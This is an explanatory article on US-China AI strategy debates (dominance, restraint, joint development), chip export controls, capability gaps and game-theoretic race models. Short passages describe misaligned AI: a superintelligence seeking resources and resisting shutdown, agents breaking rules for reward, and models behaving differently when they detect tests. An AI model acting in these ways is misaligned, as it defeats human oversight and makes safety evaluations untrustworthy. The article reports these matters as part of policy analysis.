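# Cooperation versus dominance as grand strategy for advanced AI

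## Three strategies and how the debate over them developed

Cooperation versus dominance is a debate about what a state should do if it expects artificial intelligence to become powerful enough to upset the balance of power between countries. It started among philosophers and computer scientists around 2014, and by autumn 2026 presidents were taking part. The United States and China matter most because their companies build nearly all of the most capable AI systems. Most of the debate is about what the United States should do about China.

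### What each strategy asks of a government

In a dominance strategy, a country seeks an AI lead large enough to let it set terms for its rivals. A government that follows this strategy in 2026 keeps the best chips from its rival, speeds up permits for data centres and power plants, avoids rules that would slow its own AI companies much, and protects their models from theft. It puts off serious bargaining with the rival until its lead is secure. In the entente strategy, a version of dominance, a coalition of democracies seeks the lead, so the government must also persuade its allies to copy its export rules.

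Under mutual restraint, rivals each limit, slow or stop the development of advanced AI. This year, that would mean opening talks on a limit both sides would obey, such as a cap on the size of training runs, and funding the inspection methods needed to make it credible. The government would also have to hold its own companies to the limit, which causes most of the domestic opposition.

Under joint development, rivals would build advanced AI in a shared project under shared control. Nobody could set up such a project within a year, so the near-term proposal is limited to joint research on safety and a plan for the institution that might follow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI research with the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans of 1946, under which an international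 authority would have taken over dangerous atomic work. Those plans failed, and the comparison can be used to argue both for and against joint development.

The strategies overlap in practice. A state can tighten its chip rules and talk about guardrails in the same week, as the United States did in November 2026, and some supporters of dominance want the lead so that they can impose restraint later. But a government cannot convincingly promise to stop at a limit while spending heavily to exceed it, so at some point it has to choose which comes first. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, want to move a polarized debate towards concrete plans. They say any good outcome needs conditions in which people keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and enough stability among competing powers for anyone to create those conditions.

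### The basic ideas

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically and militarily relevant intellectual work as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all of that work. "Advanced AI" is a looser term for anything at or beyond human level across most intellectual work. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, so an American official who talks about SI may mean ordinary AI such as chatbots.

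The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short. AI systems that can do AI research could build better successors, which could in turn build even better ones. Researchers call the runaway version of this process an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably visible in the work AI coding agents already do for AI developers. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

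Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. It can arise in ordinary training, where developers reward a proxy for what they want and a capable system may find some other way to collect the reward. Even when the behaviour looks right, many different goals could have produced it, and the developers may only discover which one the system has when it faces a new situation. A misaligned superintelligence would have reason to gather resources and prevent its own shutdown, even without any hostility towards people, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach once the system is shut down. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the system.

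Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. It is the easiest input to AI for a government to control. Ideas spread and thieves can copy a trained model, but chips are physical objects, and Taiwan makes a large share of the advanced ones. American policy has therefore worked mainly through export controls, legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to a rival.

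A decisive strategic advantage is a lead that would let its holder impose its will on all rivals. The most concrete fear is that one state's AI could locate another's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence, and so neutralise the other's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence's efforts to do this. Others expect spies to wipe out any lead before it matters. Yet a state that merely fears a rival's decisive advantage has a reason to race. This creates a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond in kind. AI makes the dilemma worse than bombers or missiles did because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count it. Each side therefore has to guess what the other has, and a cautious planner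 will guess on the high side.

### Five assumptions that divide the camps

People who accept all of these definitions still reach opposite conclusions, mostly because they answer five questions differently.

1. How decisive would a lead be? If a few months' head start could bring a decisive strategic advantage, coming second is intolerable. If rivals would catch up or find countermeasures, the prize is smaller and justifies less risk.
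2. How likely is loss of control? A race that ends in a misaligned superintelligence has no winner, so the higher this probability, the weaker the case for running.
3. How soon will advanced AI come? A short timeline favours whoever is ahead today and leaves diplomats little time. A long one gives them time, and gives the laggard time too.
4. Can rivals be trusted? The question covers whether the other side wants to dominate and whether it would keep a bargain once it had signed one.
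5. Can agreements be verified? Good inspection can substitute for trust. Without it, mutual restraint depends on goodwill between governments that have little.

Someone who believes both that a lead would be decisive and that loss of control is likely will find racing and falling behind about equally frightening. People who hold both beliefs wrote much of the literature.

### From collaboration to chip controls, 2014 to 2022

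In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which gave the debate much of its vocabulary, including "decisive strategic advantage". Bostrom expected competing projects to skimp on safety to get ahead. He preferred collaboration, which he thought would reduce haste, leave more room for safety work, make violence between rivals less likely and spread the benefits more widely. The book mainly persuaded people that the subject was respectable. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it, and researchers who had avoided discussing superintelligence began to hold conferences on it. Collaboration was easy for them to favour because few had a particular pair of countries in mind.

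The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, held one of those conferences in January 2017 at Asilomar in California. The participants agreed on 23 principles. The one on races is that teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Another is that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity rather than one state or organisation. Leading figures at the main AI laboratories signed the principles. They gave up little by signing, because the principles were not binding and no government was a party to them.

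Governments were already moving toward competition. In July 2017 China's State Council set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and American officials began to see AI as a contest with China. The following year Congress created the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that the United States was not ready to compete with China in AI and urged it to stay at least two generations ahead in chipmaking. They treated AI as a broad military and economic technology and hardly discussed AGI.

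In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned the idea of a fixed margin, saying that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department cut China off from the top AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Officials defended the controls by pointing to the Chinese military's uses of AI. Whatever the motive, compute had become, and remains, the main instrument of American AI strategy.

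### The alarm of 2023 and the turn to racing

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the chip controls, and its successor model GPT-4 in March 2023. The improvement between them persuaded many researchers whom a decade of argument had not. That month the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories, in an open letter, to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no major laboratory paused. In May a one-sentence statement listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. This time the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Rendall and colleagues give more weight to the signatories with no tie to the industry. This seems reasonable, because a company that warns about the power of its own product is also advertising it.

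In November 2023 the British government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both signed the closing declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test such models. For a few months it seemed that governments might attempt restraint. Even then, Washington was pursuing dominance as well as cooperation. Two weeks before the summit it had tightened its chip export controls to cover the slightly weaker chips that the American chip designer Nvidia had made for China to comply with the 2022 limits.

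Opinion shifted toward seeking a lead in 2024, mostly because AGI seemed closer. Models kept improving as developers used more compute, and people inside the laboratories began to talk of AGI within two or three years. On that schedule, a treaty would come too late, and the lead that mattered was the one the United States already had. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a healthy lead would let the country slow down at the dangerous moment and use the extra time to work on safety. Misalignment had until then been the main argument for cooperation, but Aschenbrenner used it to argue for speed. In October, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that democracies seek the lead as a coalition, and the physicist Max Tegmark replied that nobody could win such a race.

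In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission accepted the premise of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that general AI could be a strategic prize, but it recommended a race where Bostrom had argued for cooperation.

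### American policy in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost less than similar American ones and upset stock markets around the world. It convinced many people in Washington that China was close behind. Opponents of the chip controls took R1 as proof that the controls had failed, while supporters took it as proof that they needed to be tighter. Donald Trump returned to office the same month, revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety and made "global AI dominance" an official aim. The Commerce Department later renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

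In July 2025 the administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, an unusually clear government statement of the dominance strategy. The plan promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", speed up the construction of data centres and sell American AI to allies. It also directed CAISI to test Chinese frontier models (the most capable ones of their time) and assess the state of the international competition.

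Chip policy was less clear. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with the earlier rules. In July it reversed itself, and in August it arranged for the government to take 15 percent of the proceeds. In December Trump went further and agreed to conditional sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. Rendall and colleagues take this repeated loosening as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race. That seems right, although officials who favoured the sales also made a dominance argument, that Chinese developers who buy American chips stay dependent on them.

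On 16 November 2026 the United States tightened its export controls again. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from Southeast Asian data centres that run on Nvidia chips, which the controls on physical exports did not cover. The Commerce Department now requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries to identify their end users, as ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences, because the department thinks buyers there are more likely than most to pass the chips on. The ban on selling China the most advanced chips remains.

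Many in Congress regard even this as too weak. The House has passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, and senators have proposed that the government track chips after sale, that Congress review licences for China, and that allies such as the Netherlands and Japan be made to match American limits on Chinese chipmakers. But the trade truce with China has sometimes taken priority over the dominance strategy. Asked why the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and added that he understood both sides.

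### The alarm of autumn 2026

People who raised the alarm about AI in the autumn of 2026 could point to actual incidents, whereas those who did so in 2023 had mostly relied on thought experiments. In August, OpenAI and the evaluation group METR published separate investigations of a hacking incident that involved AI agents, OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Rendall and colleagues cite this incident, along with a July security incident at the UK AI Security Institute, as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them in pursuit of reward. They also report that frontier models can frequently recognise a test and sometimes change their behaviour for it. If so, a model's good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it used to be. None of this proves that a superintelligence would escape control.

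By mid-September the US and Chinese governments were both voicing concern about AI while still racing to develop it, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned about misuse. He wrote that AI in hostile hands could threaten the country's political and ideological security, and that systems such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT made it easier to turn software flaws into weapons. The US debate was more about developers losing control of AI. Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, proclaiming, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His administration has cited the danger of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate, and it kept that position despite the alarm.

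### Who leads in December 2026

American companies do. How far ahead they are depends on the test.

Epoch AI, a research group, pools the results of dozens of benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, never by less than four and once by 14. The gap has not shrunk steadily. SCSP, a think tank Schmidt founded after his commission closed, traced it in index points in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026). It was roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, and 9 by November 2025. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek's new V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI's mandate to advance American leadership is a reason for some caution, but its evaluation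 included two sets of problems that developers could not have trained on, which is a good check on inflated scores.

Two months later, a new Chinese model cast doubt on the estimates of a comfortable American lead. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Axios, in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), reported that it had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at one kind of coding. Moonshot also planned to make the model open-weight, so that anyone could download it and run it on their own machines. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July, but by mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer American models.

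Government testers had meanwhile found a large gap between Kimi K3 and the strongest American models in cyber capabilities, the area that worries security officials most. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to take over a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached between 28 and 29. The testers also gave each model 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser and asked it to build working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. The results are preliminary, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Even so, a model can come close to the best on general benchmarks and still lag badly in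 a skill that matters to a military.

Some published figures make the contest look much closer. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7 percent ahead in March and the lead changing hands several times since early 2025. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, gives about 3 percent. These numbers are less striking than they sound. The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 158 on Epoch's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163, which is also a difference of about 3 percent, but that percentage means very little because the index has no natural zero. It is better to measure the gap in time. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or about four months. At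 that rate, Kimi K3 was two or three months behind Fable 5. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reached 166, which would put Kimi K3 about four months behind. This conversion from points to months is rough and ignores Chinese releases since July.

The latest evidence slightly favours the Americans. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, in a comparison that included new Chinese models. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese developers could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers.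 Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies, which it accuses of using fraudulent accounts. SCSP wants a tougher response but concedes that benchmark scores cannot separate what Chinese engineers copied from what they worked out themselves. The difference matters for forecasting because copying can keep a developer close to the leader but does not put it ahead. An American lead of four to nine months in released models is a fair summary of the estimates as of December 2026.

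Trump says the United States is ahead in AI and will stay ahead. On 19 November he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and the two agreed that AI should have at least minimal guardrails but did not settle what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation meant to hold the technology back. Chinese leaders say they want faster development, technological self-reliance, control over the risks, and a global framework for governing AI. Analysts disagree about whether that amounts to racing. Rendall and colleagues see little sign in China's public conduct of a dash for superintelligence, and they worry that American talk of a race may provoke one.

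## Is advanced AI a superweapon or a general-purpose technology?

How decisive an AI lead would be depends on what kind of technology advanced AI turns out to be. Some strategists see it as a superweapon that would let the first state to hold it disarm its rivals. Others see it as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which is used in most of the economy but whose benefits come slowly, as people learn to use it. Both views could be partly right, since nuclear physics produced both bombs and power stations, but a government still has to decide which to plan for.

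A government that expects advanced AI to be a superweapon would believe it must get there first, so it would concentrate money on a few laboratories, guard their models, deny chips to its rival and perhaps consider sabotage if it fell behind. It might instead conclude that nobody should race to build one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) compares today's race with the nuclear one around 1960 and argues for a new détente based on AI arms control.

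If AI is like electricity, the advantage goes to the country that adopts it most widely over decades. Governments should then spend on training engineers and helping ordinary firms use existing AI. A chip control that delays China's best model by six months would be a major success if AI is a superweapon, but it would hardly matter in a contest lasting decades.

### From automated research to weapons

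The superweapon argument is that AI systems will take over much of scientific research, including research on AI, so the country with the best systems will make years of progress in months. That country will use the progress to build weapons, sensors and cyber tools its rivals cannot match. It will then use these to neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent, after which it can dictate terms. The argument requires all of this to happen before the rival catches up.

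Automated research is the best supported part, because AI agents already do some of the work at AI companies. An AI system might, for example, find a mathematical weakness in the cryptography that protects the internet, and a state that kept the discovery secret could exploit the weakness until someone else noticed it.

Such an advantage might not last, though. In 2024 the United States published new cryptographic standards designed to withstand quantum computers. A weakness in the older methods would not necessarily affect the new standards, so organisations could switch to them. A competitor with similar AI systems might also find the same weakness independently.

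Turning research into weapons is usually slower, as James Fearon stresses in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). An AI system might have a good idea for a drone swarm, but people must still build the factories, settle thousands of production details and train an army to use it. The people making those decisions have conflicting interests, and Fearon doubts that more intelligence would remove the conflicts.

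Cyber weapons are the exception because they don't require building factories. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to the US Senate, Jim Mitre (2025) listed the danger of a "wonder weapon" first. Mitre works at the research organisation RAND but was giving a personal opinion. His example was a "splendid first cyber strike" that would leave the victim unable to retaliate with a cyberattack of its own. The victim would still have its missiles, however. Mitre also told the senators that adopting a technology has mattered more in military history than making the breakthrough.

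In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from the public. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. But after a flaw is found, the software's maintainers still have to write a fix, and its users have to install it.

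Slow adoption helps an attacker who targets software, because the attacker needs only a flaw that nobody has repaired yet. In other areas, slow adoption is usually a reason to doubt the superweapon argument. Defenders can use the same tools to search their own software for flaws before anyone attacks it.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Fearon thinks the superweapon argument fails here. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so even a very weak state can deter a strong one. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 percent as many people as the United States, yet its bombs make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if its army is losing.

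To escape this, a country would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at about the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Fearon does not see how any AI system could reliably estimate the odds, because the necessary data do not exist.

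The defender has easy ways to make the attacker's task harder. It can deploy decoys, or move its launchers in random patterns that no intelligence can predict. If AI made missile submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where no hostile navy can follow. A cyber attack might briefly disable the command system, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. Stricter air-gapping (keeping computers physically disconnected from outside networks) would make even a brief success unlikely.

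A perfect missile defence looks no easier. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and an attacker can launch more of them, along with decoys. Bombs can also be delivered without missiles. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small devices into the enemy's cities along drug-trafficking routes. Worry about American missile defence already seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo.

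The usual answer to Fearon is that nobody knows what a superintelligence could do. Fearon replies that if people can assume it has any power that physics allows, no policy makes much sense, including racing, and nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. This seems right as an objection to that way of arguing, but it does not prove that the limits he expects are real.

A better objection is that countermeasures take time. Governments would have to notice the threat, agree on a response and build it, and a fast takeoff would leave them less time. But the attacker would need new sensors, missiles and interceptors, which also take time to build and are hard to hide. A well-prepared nuclear power would probably keep its deterrent, but Fearon's argument is weaker for a power that has neglected its defences.

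A surviving deterrent would not make the world safe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. If they think a rival is about to disarm them, they may attack first, even if the rival couldn't have done it. Some of the countermeasures are also frightening, such as missiles that need no contact with their commanders after launch. Fearon also allows that AI could help a country achieve goals short of disarming a rival. Better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and if only one side could shut down its enemy's command networks, its conventional forces could have a large advantage for a while.

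### Would spies close the gap?

The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, was largely a copy of an American design that spies had passed to Moscow. It ended a four-year monopoly. A trained AI model should be easier to steal, because it is a file. If the American lead is four to nine months, one successful theft could erase it, at least for the stolen model.

A country that steals an AI model still needs the chips to run it. A rival with ten times the compute can run ten times as many copies to work on weapons or on the next model, and may have a better model by the time the stolen one is running. Espionage therefore threatens a lead in ideas more than a lead in compute. For the superweapon argument to hold, the leader would still have to do a great deal with its compute advantage in a short time.

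### Why being first may matter less

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has developed the fullest theory of why inventing a technology first may not bring power. He argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do. Many scholars have assumed instead that it rises by dominating the newest industries.

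Ding's evidence comes mainly from three industrial revolutions, which the review *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses. Britain led the first because it had many competent mechanics and engineers, some of whom learned at night lectures. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but the United States had the productivity boom of the 1990s because computers had spread more widely there.

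Ding thinks the United States is again better placed, because more of its institutions train AI engineers to a decent standard than China's do. He advises Washington to concentrate on "running fast" rather than on restricting China's access to advanced technology, according to CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*. He also calls turning away Chinese students self-destructive. The advice about restrictions does not quite follow from the theory, because every AI agent in a Chinese factory or office needs compute, so chip controls could slow adoption in China as well as invention.

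The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that the theory is of little use to policymakers, because they can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight and few politicians will work for a benefit that arrives decades later. Ding answers that researchers can spot candidates early, for example by counting how many different kinds of patent use a technology's vocabulary. David Kang, another reviewer, thinks Japan was too small to catch up with America, whereas China, with four times the American population, would need only a quarter of American output per head to do so. Ding replies that efficiency matters as well as size. China's economy is also smaller relative to America's, at about 65 percent, than Japan's was in the early 1990s, when it reached 71 percent.

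Three revolutions are a small sample, though Ding also compares more countries statistically. The theory is also about economic power. If Fearon is right, even a country that AI made vastly richer could not use its wealth to conquer a nuclear-armed rival, and would struggle to coerce one. But it might gain great influence over everyone else.

### Is AI spreading like electricity?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for slow change in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish three stages: inventing AI methods, developing products, and the long process by which people and institutions learn to use them, when most of the benefits and harms occur. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from electrifying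 their old plants, and the large gains came after they had rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

AI has met similar obstacles. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, often for good reason. One tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the inputs its developers had given it was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

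Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for an arms race between countries over civilian AI. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, and that a country that deploys unsafe AI will mostly hurt itself. But they expressly leave military AI out of the comparison, so a reader could accept their account of civilian AI and still fear that AI could become a superweapon.

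The main objection to their history is that AI agents could spread much faster than electric motors did. An agent can work through the computers and software a firm already has, and can do some of the integration itself. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who also reviewed Ding's book, ask whether AI might be unique because it could spread by replicating itself. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a post on a personal blog, oliviahelens makes the simpler point that gradual effects do not prove that a technology resembles earlier ones.

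Narayanan and Kapoor respond in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that having access to AI does not mean using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on a given day. They expect even self-improving AI to face limits from laws, habits and institutions that better engineering cannot remove. But they admit their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

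More recent evidence is mixed. In a 2026 Deloitte survey, almost a quarter of the firms surveyed said they made at least moderate use of agents. That is fast adoption for such a new product, although the survey covered only firms already using AI. Only one in five said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents, so institutions may be adapting more slowly than the software is spreading.

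Programming should be a good test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because agents are good at it and the work is already digital. If they are right, the amount of useful software will grow much less than the amount of code, because reviewing the code, deciding what to build and finding users will take up more of the effort. Even that result would reveal little about how AI could become a superweapon, because an intelligence agency looking for flaws in foreign software or a laboratory using AI to build its next model does not need customers.

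### Contests without a finish line

Many people in the debate see advanced AI as something between a superweapon and a general-purpose technology. Anthropic's chief executive wants democracies to seek the lead together, but the company denies that the competition has an end point. On that view, a country could need a lead and still have to keep working to maintain it.

Researchers at RAND divide the contest into five races, which Brian Jackson calls a pentathlon in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026). Countries compete to develop AGI, adopt AI across their economies, dominate the global market for AI systems, and use AI for military and intelligence purposes. The fifth task is to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. A country can lead in one of these and trail in another, so there may be no single leader.

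Jackson borrows Ding's idea of a sprint to advanced AI followed by a marathon to make use of it, and adds the damage done by accidents. AI agents have already leaked sensitive information and deleted companies' code. If such incidents become common, the important measure is AI's benefit minus that damage. A country that loses the sprint could then overtake the winner by having fewer accidents or recovering from them faster, which would make safety work a way to compete.

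The scheme works only if winning one race does not decide the others. Jackson deliberately considers futures between radical abundance and human extinction, and a state that could use AGI to disarm its rivals would not need to win the marathon. But governments can repair software faster and isolate their nuclear command systems without knowing which future is coming. Both measures would make a disarming strike harder, and faster repairs would also reduce the harm from ordinary AI accidents and attacks.

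## The race as a game, and how the risk of losing control changes it

The most common argument against slowing down is that rival countries would not slow down too. An American who makes this argument may agree that the world would be safer if every country slowed down. But on this view, the United States and China each gain by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

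Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950, and its name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray. A promise to cooperate gives little assurance here because each side gains by breaking it.

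In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, and to defect if it doesn't. An agreement can last as long as each side believes the other will keep it. The danger of losing control of AI could turn the race into a trust dilemma, because losing control would harm the winner as much as the loser.

### A race that nobody can leave

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster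 at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Teams take more risks when they dislike each other more and when cutting corners does more to improve their chances of winning. Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely.

Surprisingly, disaster can become more likely when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. For two teams at maximum enmity, with μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, because both choose complete safety. The chance rises to 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 percent if both teams know both capabilities. Halving the enmity lowers the last two figures to 19 and 23 percent.

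Knowledge is dangerous in this model because a team can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that learns it is weak will give up a lot of safety for a chance of winning. When all capabilities are public, the leader must cut corners just enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting more, which is very dangerous in a close race but safe with a wide lead.

That last point gives some support to the case for dominance, but the model is a poor argument for secrecy. Its teams cannot agree to slow down, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement would need.

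### When accelerating is the best choice

Governments have a choice about how fast to go. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, modelled that choice with two countries. Each decides once, without knowing what the other has decided, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. The model needs four symbols:

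- A is the value of getting AGI first.
- B is the value of coming second and adopting what the other country has built.
- x is the probability that a country at the baseline pace still comes first against one that accelerates. It is less than 0.5.
- c is the cost of the added danger from misuse, loss of control or war between great powers. Both countries pay it if either one accelerates.

If the rival stays at the baseline pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Coming first is worth A − B more than coming second, so the country's expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it loses c by accelerating. If the gain is larger than c, the country should accelerate whatever its rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, the game is a coordination game with the structure of a trust dilemma.

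For example, if x = 0.3, A = 10 and B = 2, the gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If c = 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the American payoff first in each cell.

| c = 1 | China: baseline | China: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| United States: baseline | 6, 6 | 3.4, 6.6 |
| United States: accelerated | 6.6, 3.4 | 5, 5 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 6.6 by accelerating and 6 by holding back. If China accelerates, the United States gets 5 by accelerating and 3.4 by holding back. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries accelerate and get 5, although each would get 6 if both held back.

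If the danger doubles to c = 2, the payoffs become:

| c = 2 | China: baseline | China: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| United States: baseline | 6, 6 | 2.4, 5.6 |
| United States: accelerated | 5.6, 2.4 | 4, 4 |

Accelerating against a cautious China now brings 5.6 instead of 6, so neither country has a reason to abandon mutual caution. But if the United States expects China to accelerate, it should still accelerate, because accelerating would bring 4 and caution only 2.4. Mistrust alone can therefore cause a race that neither side wants.

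Governments could also change the game without anyone becoming more afraid of AI. If the winner shared enough of the benefits to raise B from 2 to 6, the gain from accelerating would fall to 0.8, and even c = 1 would make mutual caution stable. Making corner-cutting less useful would also reduce this gain. Abraham and colleagues find that in a version where the countries choose repeatedly, the profits from AI during the race matter as well.

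Other additions make cooperation harder. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding AI "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. But a growing danger to everyone, from misuse, misalignment or the spread of AGI, could create conditions for cooperation.

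### How likely would disaster have to be?

RAND's c combines how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be. To separate the two, suppose a country that builds superintelligence alone gets W if the system stays under control and D, a large negative number, if it does not. If nobody builds it, everyone gets zero. If p is the probability of losing control, a country that breaks a mutual pause has an expected payoff of (1 − p)W − p|D|, which is negative once p exceeds W/(W + |D|).

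Neither side gains by breaking the pause once the risk of doom passes a certain threshold. That threshold is 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

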